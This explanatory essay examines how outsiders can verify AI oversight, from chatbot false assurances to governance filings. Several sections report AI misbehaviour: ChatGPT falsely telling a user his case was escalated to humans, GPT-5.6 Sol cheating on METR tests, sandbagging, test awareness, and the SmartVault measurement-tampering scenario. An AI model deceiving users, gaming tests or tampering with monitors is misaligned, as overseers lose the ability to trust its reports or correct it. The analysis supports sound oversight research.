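| Coverage | No evidence that a safety team examined the conversation | Images continued on January 6, and AP reported a restriction on January 9 | xAI published new prompts, but outsiders cannot see how it controls the running model |

In both chatbot cases, the problems mainly concerned the use and coverage of oversight mechanisms. A true statement that a mechanism exists can make a false statement about its use more believable, as it did for Brooks.

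### Intent and error rates

The transcript can be explained without assuming that ChatGPT intended to deceive Brooks, although Nolan's article describes it as lying. Language models produce text that fits the request and the conversation so far. Brooks demanded a report, and ChatGPT replied as a conscientious employee who had filed one would. Grok's users asked for remorse and then for defiance, and it produced both. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, attributed part of the Brooks case to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user.

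Training can strengthen that tendency. OpenAI acknowledged that an April 2025 update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company says it withdrew the update, and it announced this before Brooks asked about pi, so the update is at most part of the explanation. His lawyers argue that withdrawing it did not solve the problem.

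Even if the system had no motive to deceive him, Brooks would have been just as wrong to think that a person was reading his case, and an investigator who looked only for signs of scheming would have missed the error.

Two cases also cannot show how often such errors happen. Both became public because something had gone wrong, and few people would report a chatbot for correctly saying it could not contact its developer. To estimate an error rate, researchers would need a large set of questions about oversight with independently established answers. They would have to test many versions of many systems, in both calm and distressed conversations, because an AI that answers correctly at first may answer incorrectly after hours of pressure. The results would also go out of date as developers replaced their models. Brooks, for example, was using GPT-4o, and OpenAI designed its successor, GPT-5,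 to be less sycophantic.

### Experiments on self-knowledge

Researchers have measured the narrower ability of models to report on their own internal workings. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025), a study from the AI company Anthropic, tested whether models notice changes to their internal activity. Lindsey recorded the pattern of numbers inside a model that corresponds to a concept, such as text in capital letters. He then added that pattern to the model's activity during an unrelated exchange and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about. Because he had chosen the concept, he could check the answer without trusting the model.

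Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best performers, detected and named the injected concept about 20% of the time under the best conditions. That is far more often than guessing would achieve, given how many concepts it could have named, but the model still failed to report most of these real changes in its own state. It usually missed weak injections, and strong ones could make its output incoherent.

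In a second experiment, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's side of a conversation and asked the model whether it had meant to say that word. The model usually said the word was an accident. When he also injected the word's concept into the model's earlier internal activity, the model was more likely to say the word was intentional and to explain why. Its answers seem to have depended on some trace of that earlier activity, which is a form of self-knowledge. But someone able to alter that activity could also change what the model reports about its intentions.

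A different method compares a model's knowledge of itself with an outsider's. In *Looking Inward*, Binder and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations, such as the second character of an answer they would give. The researchers trained other models to make the same predictions from records of the first model's behaviour. If a model had no special access to itself, the outsider should have done as well. In one comparison, Meta's Llama 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a generally more capable model, predicted Llama's behaviour correctly 31.8% of the time. The advantage held on simple tasks, but the researchers could not reproduce it on more complex ones.

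Models also leave things out when they explain their answers. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) added hints to multiple-choice questions. When a model changed its answer to match a hint, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. In most of these cases, a user who read the reasoning would not have learned what had changed the answer.

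All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may score better. Unlike users, the researchers knew the right answer in advance because they had planted the concept or the hint.

### Knowledge of outside institutions

Even with perfect introspection, ChatGPT could not have determined whether anyone at OpenAI was reading Brooks's messages, because that was a fact about the company's staff and computer systems, not the model's internal activity. A model can get information about institutions only from its training data, its instructions, the rest of the conversation, or tools, which are functions that let it search for information or send a message to another system.

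Training data and instructions can be outdated or one-sided, and tools have limits too. If a tool let a model file a report and gave it a case number, the model would have evidence that the report was submitted, but not that a person had opened it. A user who saw the number in the chat would still need to confirm it with the company, because a model could invent one.

Better self-knowledge could help in a more limited way. A model that could reliably identify which tools it had, and which of its statements had no source, could have told Brooks that it was unable to contact OpenAI or see whether the company had flagged his conversation. It could then have suggested that he report the conversation to OpenAI directly. OpenAI accepts reports of problematic ChatGPT conversations from people and reviews them using automated systems and a trained team, according to its help page *How we identify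 problematic content on our services for individuals*.

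## What if the AI also shapes the logs, the tests and the sensors?

An AI system can also influence the test results, activity logs or camera footage that an investigator might check instead of trusting the system's account of its own oversight. By 2026 Anthropic was using its models to repair test software, grade transcripts and rate the company's own research, so the models influenced much more than their own chat replies.

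### Claude Opus 4.6 debugs its own tests

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 with a system card, the document in which a developer reports how it tested a model. The *System Card* (2026) discloses that "the evaluation process itself increasingly relies on our models". Staff had used Opus 4.6 extensively to "debug its own evaluation infrastructure, analyze results, and fix issues under time pressure". Evaluation infrastructure is the software that gives a model its tasks, runs its answers and records the scores. Anthropic warns that "a misaligned model", meaning one that pursues goals its developer did not intend, "could influence the very infrastructure designed to measure its capabilities".

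Suppose a scoring program keeps crashing. An engineer asks the model to find the fault, the model proposes a code change, and the engineer accepts it because the crashes stop. If the change also altered what counts as a correct answer, every later score would carry the error. The model would have said nothing false, and the engineer could honestly sign a report of the results. Anthropic warns that teams may accept code changes they do not fully understand. The damage would be the same whether the model altered the scoring deliberately or by mistake.

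Anthropic thinks the risk was not significant this time because it believes models trained under its current practices are unlikely to have dangerous, coherent misaligned goals, and because it found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6.

The absence of evidence is the weaker reason, because it rests partly on tests of the kind in question. If a model had corrupted the tests, the company would expect to see a clean result. This is the circularity that Alston described. The belief about training practices avoids it to the extent that the belief draws on earlier models and on research done without Opus 4.6. But that belief is a general expectation about models of this type, and it provides little evidence about whether a particular change to a scoring program was sound.

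In *Claude Opus 4.6*, a multi-part review of the system card, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that the forecaster and policy researcher Peter Wildeford objected to the release. One of Wildeford's main objections was that Opus 4.6 and other Claude models had done so much of the evaluating. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was right to release the model with the precautions it chose, but that its process for making such decisions was breaking down.

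Some of the evidence did come from elsewhere. The UK AI Security Institute tested an early version of Opus 4.6, but for only three working days. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff to judge whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher, because it passed most of the automated tests and they were no longer useful. Two respondents at first answered that the model could already do this, and three that it probably could within three months, given better supporting software. Anthropic contacted all five and reported that they had either meant a different threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection, which brought the count to zero. Mowshowitz asked whether the follow-up had in effect reminded them which answer the company needed. The model did not write the survey answers, so the problem with the test software does not affect them, but Anthropic collected them,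 questioned the inconvenient ones and published the total.

Anthropic also corrected some of its published scores. In February and March 2026 it ran a better program for detecting cheating, which flagged answers that the original program had missed. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, the best score for a single copy of the model fell from 83.97% to 83.73%. With several copies working together, the program flagged 11 answers, and the model still got 8 of them right when Anthropic reran those problems with the leaked solutions blocked. Anthropic could make these tiny corrections because it had kept the transcripts and could examine them with a different tool. A fault that also affected the transcripts would have been much harder to find.

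Engineers can check test software that a model has helped to repair by running an older model with known scores through it and seeing whether its scores change. This would catch a general fault, but not one that affects only the new model. To catch that, people who understand the code could review each change, or an outside team could run a sample of the same tasks on software that the model has never worked on.

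### Who selects what people read

AI models also influence evidence by selecting which parts of it people see. For example, Anthropic checked for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately scores below its ability so that its developer underestimates it. The company drew 1,000 random transcripts from its tests of dangerous abilities and had an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, grade them for signs of refusal, deliberate inaccuracy or low effort. A researcher then read the grader's comments on the transcripts it had scored as suspicious and found no explicit sandbagging.

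The random draw is a strength, because no model chose the thousand transcripts. But the researcher then examined only the cases that Sonnet 4.5 had marked. Anthropic acknowledges that sufficiently subtle sandbagging could escape this check if the model never put its intention into words. Anthropic could rely less on the grader if the researcher also read, say, 50 of the transcripts that the grader passed.

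A company might also worry that Claude models would grade one another too leniently. Anthropic tested for this by labelling transcripts as written by Claude or by another model and comparing the grades. After adjusting for differences in content, it found only a small bias. Mowshowitz points out that the experiment fails if the grader can recognise Claude's writing regardless of the label.

Selection matters even more in monitoring, where there is too much material for people to read. In August 2026, about 30,000 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, were running at any one time on Anthropic's busiest internal platform. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, one monitor checked every action before it was carried out and blocked about one in 47,000. Another flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of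 those reached a person. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* puts the flagged share at one or two transcripts per thousand. Together, these figures imply that there were 50 to 100 million transcripts a week and that about one in every one to two million reached a person through this review.

Such a ratio may be sensible if most of the work is harmless and the monitors are good at ranking it. But a regulator who learns that "humans review the most serious cases" should ask how those cases are selected. If a model closely related to the monitored one selects them, a blind spot they share would keep the relevant cases from human reviewers.

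### Claude rates how much Claude leads

The same monitoring figures appeared in September 2026 alongside a new measure, the Anthropic R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of the company's research and development its AI performs. The index uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, full autonomy. At AL4 the AI "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic estimated that 26% of its AI research and development was at AL4 in August, up from less than 1% in February, and that none was at AL5.

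Anthropic had its own models make these ratings from internal work records, including Slack messages. Business Today reports that the company acknowledged the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method. The index could be wrong if a model misjudges a record, or if the record itself is misleading, which is a risk because an AI that leads a project may well write much of its documentation.

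A biased rating could lean either way. A company preparing to sell shares might welcome a high figure as a sign of technical progress, or a low one as a sign of control. A model biased toward flattering its developer might overstate Claude's role, while one biased toward avoiding scrutiny would understate it. The rise from below 1% to 26% could also partly reflect a change in how staff write up their work. An outsider with only the published number cannot tell these possibilities apart.

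Researchers could check the ratings with modest effort by drawing 400 items at random, interviewing the staff involved and rating each item themselves. They could then estimate the true share to within about four percentage points, enough to distinguish 26% from 15% or 40%. They would have to draw the items from a complete list of the work, prepared without the rating model.

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, has since examined a related question. It spent about 11 weeks in the autumn of 2026 analysing internal data that Anthropic supplied, and interviewed employees. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that much of the speed-up came from AI, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. This supports the general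 picture behind the index, but METR measured the pace of progress, not the share of work that Claude leads. Readers also have limited means of checking METR's findings. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the company had "redacted a lot" to protect commercial secrets and avoid showing others how to go faster, in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

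### GPT-5.6 Sol and the problem of scoring

A model's behavior can determine what a test result means, even when an outside body runs the test on its own software. METR (2026) published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR gives a model software tasks and calculates its 50% time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes more than 100 tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a full day.

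GPT-5.6 Sol often passed tasks by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method the task prohibited. METR calls this cheating, and detected it more often in this model than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same software. The estimate therefore depended on how METR scored those attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
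|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the tasks |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. Each treatment measures something different, and none isolates what the model can do. Counting an attempt that used a shortcut as a failure understates the model's ability if it could have solved the task properly. Counting it as a success credits the model with solving a problem it may only have sidestepped. Discarding such attempts left METR with no data on several of the longest and most informative tasks, which is why the interval extends to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

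METR considered none of the three a robust measurement. A regulator whose rules took effect at a time horizon of 40 hours would reach opposite decisions depending on which row it used. Running the same tests again would not resolve the uncertainty, since the model would presumably keep cheating. METR adds that the prompts and the exact task wording can affect how often a model cheats, so part of the variation comes from the testers' own choices.

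All three figures also assume that METR found all the cheating. Any cheating it missed was counted as an honest success, even in the most cautious row.

The outside test gave no clear answer, but METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research. It based this on the long-term trend in AI abilities and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared, so the outside evaluator relied partly on evidence from the developer. OpenAI also had the legal right to stop METR from publishing conclusions that relied on confidential information. METR says the company's review changed none of its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

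METR was somewhat reassured by the model's bad behaviour, because it was fairly overt and OpenAI's monitoring had caught and reported instances of it inside the company. METR reasoned that if OpenAI could detect these faults, it would probably detect more dangerous ones. But if a future model misbehaved much less, METR might become more worried, since the model could have learned to avoid detection. Fewer reported incidents could mean either better conduct or worse monitoring, and METR says that telling these apart requires deep access to a developer's internal systems, which a standard pre-release test does not provide.

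### Evaluation awareness

A test of behaviour is informative only if the model behaves in the test as it would in ordinary use. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. Researchers notice it most easily when a model writes in its reasoning that a scenario looks like a test, which they call verbalised awareness. A model can also respond to signs of a test without mentioning them, which is harder to measure.

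We can use invented numbers to calculate how much less evidence a pass provides when an unsafe model recognises the test. Suppose a safe model passes 95% of the time. An unsafe model passes 10% of the time if it does not recognise the test, and 95% of the time if it does, because it then behaves like a safe one. An overseer starts out 50% confident that the model is safe.

| How often the unsafe model recognises the test | Likelihood ratio of a pass | Confidence after a pass |
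|---|---|---|
| Never | 9.5 | 90% |
| Half the time | 1.8 | 64% |
| Nine times in ten | 1.1 | 52% |
| Always | 1 | 50% |

If the model recognises nine in ten tests, a pass gives the overseer about as little evidence of safety as the chatbot's own assurance did in the earlier worked example. Testing is still worthwhile because a failure would lower to 27% her confidence that the model is safe, since safe models seldom fail.

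Counting how often a model mentions being tested is not enough to establish whether it can recognise tests. Opus 4.6 mentioned being in a test less often than its predecessor, Opus 4.5, but further analysis by Anthropic and outside testers suggested that it could often distinguish tests from real use without mentioning it. The UK AI Security Institute similarly found that Opus 4.6 brought up testing less often than Opus 4.5 but was better at identifying a test when asked. Mowshowitz expects such mentions to rise as models become able to notice tests, and then to fall as they stop remarking on them. A low count could therefore come from a very simple model or a very capable one.

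Anthropic tried to measure directly how Opus 4.6's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour. Its researchers located patterns in the model's internal activity that correspond to being in a test, suppressed them, and repeated the behavioural tests. Some kinds of bad behaviour increased modestly, particularly cooperation with harmful instructions, while most other results barely changed. The ordinary tests may therefore have made Opus 4.6 look somewhat safer than it is. Alternatively, checking whether it is in a test may be part of how the model recognises a suspicious request, in which case the suppression also weakened a safeguard that would work in real use. The method is also limited because it reduced what the model wrote about being tested but had much less effect on awareness that the model did not express.

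Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests models for deception, had the same problem as an outside evaluator. Opus 4.6's outputs referred so often to being tested that Apollo could not reach a formal assessment in the time it had. Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, said it was becoming hard to tell a model that is "genuinely aligned" from one that is responding to the test. Séb Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind, was less alarmed. He argued that tests share recognisable wording and components, so any capable model will infer that it is in one and will naturally act differently in an artificial setting. Krier may well be right about the cause, but the evidence is lost either way, because the overseer needs to know how the model acts when nothing about the situation looks artificial.

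Testers can recover some of that evidence. They can build tests from real tasks, which give a model fewer clues that it is being tested. They can also compare results that ought to move together, which Mowshowitz considers the best defence against sandbagging. If a model improves sharply at ordinary biology but not at the closely related skills that a weapon would require, testers should investigate why. Anthropic also uses the highest score from any version of the model during training, which helps because earlier scores still count if a model begins to hold back late in training.

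### The SmartVault

In each of these cases, people still had some evidence that the model had not touched. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report for the Alignment Research Center by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, describes a thought experiment in which they have none. An AI runs the doors, locks and robotic arms of a vault that holds a diamond. The machinery is too complicated for the owners to follow, so they watch the diamond through a camera and judge the AI by what they see.

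The owners of a diamond train an AI to guard it in a vault. They show people the video that would follow from each plan and reward the plans whose video looks good. Normally the diamond appears in the video because it is in the vault. But if a thief takes the diamond and puts a screen showing its image in front of the camera, the owners will still see a diamond on its stand and approve the plan.

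The reward depends on the camera's picture, so training favours whatever produces the best picture. If guarding the diamond keeps it in view in 90% of break-ins, and a false image shows it in place in 99%, people will reward the false image more often. They reward deception without intending to, because they judge whether a plan succeeded using a camera that the AI can affect. This is called measurement tampering, where a sensor shows a good result without the good outcome it was meant to measure.

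The internal workings of an AI that can plan around thieves probably contain information about where the diamond is. Christiano, Cotra and Xu therefore ask whether the owners could train a second component, the reporter, to read that information and answer the question "Is the diamond still in the vault?" The owners would train it on cases where they already know the answer.

Two kinds of reporter would do equally well in that training. The direct translator reports what the AI's internal information indicates about the diamond. The human simulator predicts what a person watching the video would believe and reports that. Their answers differ only when the video is false, in which case the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe. If the training data includes a few such cases, the owners will have mistakenly labelled them "safe", and the human simulator will score higher than the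 direct translator.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" considers many ways of favouring the direct translator, such as penalising reporters that are too complex or take too long to compute. For each, it describes a situation in which training might still produce a human simulator. These arguments concern the worst case and don't measure how often that would happen.

Adding a second camera helps a great deal if the AI cannot reach it, because a false image in front of the first camera will then contradict the second camera's picture. If the AI can alter both, two matching pictures prove little more than one. Between these extremes, each additional sensor makes deception harder, until guarding the diamond becomes easier for the AI than faking its presence. The more capable the AI, the more sensors this takes. Having at least one camera that sends its picture by a route the AI cannot alter therefore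 matters more than the number of cameras.

Likewise, the minutes, video and vote log of a safety board's meeting amount to one source if a single AI system prepared all three.

### Can researchers detect measurement tampering?

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, by Fabien Roger, Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), later turned the thought experiment into something researchers can test. It introduced four collections of text examples, one of them a simplified version of the diamond problem. Each example comes with several measurements meant to show whether a good outcome occurred. In some examples all the measurements are positive because the outcome was good, and in others because something interfered with them.

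The task is to distinguish genuine positive measurements from tampered ones, using a language model trained to predict the measurements and a set of simpler examples known to be free of tampering. The model's internal activity may differ depending on what leads it to predict a positive measurement. A detector can learn the usual pattern from the trusted examples, then flag cases where the same prediction seems to have a different cause. The best methods beat simple alternatives on most of the datasets but scored lower than a detector given correct labels could.

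In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Alex Mallen and colleagues (2023) trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the text. They then fitted probes, simple statistical tools that read a model's internal activity, and found that these could often identify the correct answer even when the model gave a wrong one. The best method recovered 89% of the accuracy gap between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75% on questions harder than those used to fit the probe.

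Later work is less encouraging. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, David Johnston, Arkajyoti Chakraborty and Nora Belrose (2025) tried a wide range of detectors on similar models. Some worked very well on particular tasks, but none worked across all the models and tasks. The researchers thought the technique might suit low-stakes uses but would need to improve before anyone relied on it for high-stakes ones.

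In all three studies, the researchers created the deception themselves, so they could check the detectors' answers. A model that learned to tamper during ordinary training might represent the deception differently. The methods also require access to the model's internal workings and examples known to be clean, and an outsider has neither. If the developer asked the same AI to run the detector and report the result, that result would again be in-channel.

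### If the AI controls every observation

A sceptic can argue that verification is impossible in principle. A sufficiently powerful AI could control every screen, document and instrument that the investigator consults, and so determine the result of every check she makes.

If the AI controls everything an investigator observes, she cannot verify whether it is under oversight. It can make each observation exactly as likely without oversight as with it. Every likelihood ratio is then 1, so no number of checks would change her initial belief. Better detectors would not help, because she would learn their results through the same AI. A digital signature would not help either if the AI controlled the device she used to check it. The AI might be honest and show her everything accurately, but she would have no way to know.

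The argument is less useful for describing any actual system. It assumes that the AI's control is total, but an investigator inside such a situation could never get evidence of this, because the AI could hide it. She has to use what she knows about machines, buildings and people to estimate how far the AI's control extends, and that knowledge suggests that the control has limits.

People learned many relevant facts before the AI existed. A lawyer who read a statute in 2015 can recall what powers it gave a regulator, and libraries still hold printed copies. An AI can misdescribe the statute to her, but it cannot change those copies. People can also communicate without using the system, such as by talking to a board member in person.

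Other parties keep their own records, often because doing so serves their own interests. In July 2026, Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion into its systems, which OpenAI later attributed to its own agents. To keep a false story consistent, an AI would have to alter the records of everyone who might be asked, including organisations it has never dealt with.

An investigator can also make her checks hard to predict. Suppose an AI has falsified 5% of a company's oversight records, and she can compare any record with an original that the AI cannot reach. If she picks 60 records at random, she has about a 5% chance (0.95^60) of missing every false one. She can do this even if she is less capable than the AI, as long as she has access to the originals and chooses the records by a method it cannot influence, such as rolling dice. If the AI falsified only one record in a thousand, a sample of 60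 would probably include no false records, so this method is better at detecting widespread falsification than a single crucial lie.

The 2026 cases give some support to the view that models still only partly control what people can see. METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating, OpenAI's staff found misconduct inside the company, and Anthropic found faults in its own scores. None of this would have happened if the models had controlled what these people could see. This support is limited because successful deceptions would not appear among the cases. Anthropic also found that Claude works fully autonomously in no measured area, which supports the same view, but Anthropic's own models rated the index behind that finding.

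How much an AI controls also depends on what people hand over to it. Anthropic's engineers let Opus 4.6 debug the test software because they were short of time, but they could have given that work to people or to another developer's model. A regulator could require a company to list every point at which a model writes, grades, filters or stores evidence about itself, and to keep at least one way of checking each important claim that doesn't depend on the model. This is much easier to do while people still understand the systems well enough to make the list.

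## What can public records show about the bodies that govern an AI?

Companies must tell governments some facts about who controls them, and outsiders can get many of these filings without going through the company or its AI. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, asked Claude for documents about Anthropic's official purpose. Claude found an online folder of the company's certificates of incorporation, the documents that create a company and set out its purpose and classes of shares. Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows the safety practices of AI companies, had obtained them from the State of Delaware and shared them. The 2021 certificate commits Anthropic to developing AI for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Later certificates replace this phrase with the "long term benefit" of humanity.

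Anyone who opens the folder in a browser no longer relies on Claude, but still has to trust that Stein-Perlman shared the documents unaltered. A reader who doubts him can order the certificates from Delaware, and then has to trust only the state's register and the people who signed the originals.

### Which records outsiders can get

The table covers the main kinds of record in the United States, where Anthropic and OpenAI are based.

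| Record | Who can get it | What a false statement can cost |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate of incorporation | Anyone, for a fee, from the state | The signer affirms the facts under penalty of perjury |
| Securities filing | Anyone, free, from the regulator's EDGAR website | Investors can sue, and a wilful falsehood can mean up to five years in prison |
| Non-profit's annual tax return | Anyone, from the tax authority or the non-profit | The signer affirms it under penalty of perjury |
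| Court record | Anyone, often for a small fee, unless a judge seals it | Perjury charges for sworn testimony, and sanctions for lawyers who file baseless claims |
| Agreement with a state attorney general | Anyone, once the office publishes it | The attorney general can take the company to court |

These penalties make a record more credible than a chat reply, but they don't mean an official has checked it. A company files a Form S-1 before it first sells shares to the public. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries a standard warning that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal securities regulator, has not "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the prospectus.

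SEC staff read drafts and ask for changes. In The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), a lawyer compares Anthropic's seven drafts and finds that the company replaced a projected figure for revenue per employee with one based on past revenue. The lawyer attributes such edits to the SEC's comments. Delaware's officials do less, mainly checking that a certificate meets the formal requirements.

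A company could also ask its AI to draft a filing. The wording would then come from the system being checked, as it does when an AI writes a safety report and a manager signs it. But directors sign a registration statement, and investors can sue them personally if it is materially false, so they have a strong reason to check the draft against the share certificates and contracts.

### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

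Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explains that Anthropic added a trust to this legal form and gave it a special class of shares. Anthropic's own account, *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, describes the trust as an independent body of five people with backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, under arrangements meant to insulate them from any financial interest in Anthropic. Their Class T shares would let them elect some of the company's directors at first and a majority by 2027.

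In *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (2024), Stein-Perlman questioned how much power the Trust had. Anthropic had mentioned "failsafe" provisions that let a large enough majority of stockholders change the Trust without the trustees' consent, but it had not said how large a majority. Lawyers describing the Trust wrote that the company and certain long-standing groups of stockholders could enforce the trust agreement, but Stein-Perlman did not know what that meant in practice. He also noted that trustees Paul Christiano and Jason Matheny, whom he considered the Trust's two experts on AI safety, had left and that nobody had replaced them by the end of May.

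He then obtained the certificate from Delaware. In *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, he reported just one moderately important piece of news, the size of the majorities needed to change the Trust's powers. He was still concerned, but he counted the absence of anything alarming as "a small positive update".

Anthropic amended the certificate in September 2026 as it prepared to sell shares. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), lists who elects each of the seven directors, based on the certificate. Common shareholders elect two (Dario and Daniela Amodei), preferred shareholders elect one, and the Trust elects four. But one of the Trust's seats had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May, so its appointees held only three of the six occupied seats, and the certificate let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break a tie. The Trust had the right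 to elect a majority of the board but had gone more than four months without filling the empty seat.

The certificate gave other shareholders no way to override the Trust, and converting the Trust's share into ordinary stock required the Trust's consent. Loops concluded that any means of dissolving the Trust must be in the trust agreement, which was not public. The certificate also referred to a voting agreement, likewise not public, that might restrict the Trust's choice of directors. The Trust does not have to file anything publicly. A careful reader of the register could therefore identify the missing documents but could not learn their contents.

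### What the stock-market filing added

Anthropic made its registration statement public on October 26, 2026, and its shares began trading on November 19, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). On the statement's cover, Anthropic states that the Trust "generally has the authority to elect and remove the Class T directors", who make up a majority of the board. Anthropic also discloses there a new Class F share, which gives a company owned by seven co-founders 50.1% of the vote on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors.

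The word "generally" covers an important exception. Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports that the Trust elects three directors outright and other shareholders elect three, with the founders holding most of the votes. The Trust nominates the seventh, but nobody can appoint or remove that director without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Daniela Amodei sits on the committee, which is allowed because the stock exchange exempts companies like Anthropic from the usual rule that nominating committees be independent.

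If the trustees and founders disagreed, the trustees could count on choosing only three of the seven directors. The Tech Portal writes that the Trust "elects four of the seven directors", which matches the cover but could lead readers to think it can freely choose all four. The directors it chooses do not have to follow its instructions, although it can remove at least three of them.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders can also overrule the Trust if the company's employees join them. That is more than Stein-Perlman could establish in 2024, when the certificate gave him the voting thresholds but left most of his questions open. The founders' special share lapses if fewer than three founders remain in their holding company for 90 consecutive days and a 450-day transition then ends, according to International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO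 Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left, but he sees it as a body for good corporate governance, not AI safety.

The first draft, which Anthropic submitted confidentially on June 1, 2026, contained no founder share and left control with the Trust, according to The Legal 500, and a later draft added the share. The public could not read any of the drafts for nearly five months, though Reuters reported the founders' holding company in September, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* notes. An investigator who searched the public registers in August would have found accurate documents and no sign of the planned change.

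Loops expressed hope that the share sale would make the trust and voting agreements public. An investigator should look for them in the registration statement's exhibit list, because SEC rules require a company to attach its charter and most of its important contracts.

These records leave little doubt that the Trust exists. They also describe its formal authority in some detail, including a limit that Anthropic's summary on the cover omits. They show much less about how the trustees use that authority. The trustees' most visible decisions are appointments, and even these can be hard to trace. Anthropic's announcement that Chris Liddell had joined the board did not mention the Trust, so loops had to infer by elimination that it had chosen him. The certificate does not require the trustees to review the version of Claude that is answering a user. Its closest provision requires notice to the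 Trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else.

### OpenAI's board dismisses Sam Altman

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. OpenAI was then a non-profit that controlled a profit-making subsidiary. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to the subsidiary but had no vote on the non-profit's board. Four of the six directors removed Altman, and they did not need to ask any investor.

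More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Within five days of firing Altman, OpenAI agreed to bring him back, and three of the four directors who had removed him gave up their seats. The new board hired a law firm, WilmerHale, to review what had happened. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the findings, but not the full report. WilmerHale concluded that the old board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal.

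Three of the four claims, existence, authority and use, held in the ordinary legal sense, because OpenAI's board was real, had the power to dismiss the chief executive, and used it. The fourth, coverage, was hardly at issue, since the board was judging an executive and not a particular model. But the board's decision did not last, because the company could not operate without the employees who were ready to leave. A researcher who had read OpenAI's governing documents the month before the dismissal would have known that the board could dismiss Altman, but not that the staff could make it take him back.

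Formal authority had some effect in this episode. Without it, the directors could not have removed Altman even for five days, and his supporters would have had no need to negotiate. But a charter is weak evidence of what will happen when a board makes a decision that the staff and main investors oppose. The same doubt applies to Anthropic's trustees, who could also face resistance from founders and employees if they used their power to replace directors.

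Court records later revealed more about how OpenAI's directors decided to dismiss Sam Altman. In October 2025 Ilya Sutskever, one of the four who made the decision, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company that he had sent the board's independent directors a 52-page memo about Altman's conduct. This is one participant's account, though he gave it under penalty of perjury. It became public about two years after the dismissal, and only because Musk had sued.

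### OpenAI's agreements with two attorneys general

OpenAI restructured in October 2025. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about 26% of the profit-making business, which became a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group. Microsoft held about 27%. The Foundation controls the Group through its right to appoint and remove the Group's directors, not through the size of its stake.

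State attorneys general supervise charities, so OpenAI negotiated its restructuring plan with two of them. Kathy Jennings of Delaware, where the company is incorporated, issued a statement that she did not object, subject to conditions. Rob Bonta of California, where it has its headquarters, signed a memorandum of understanding with the company. Both offices published the terms, so readers do not have to rely on OpenAI's description of them.

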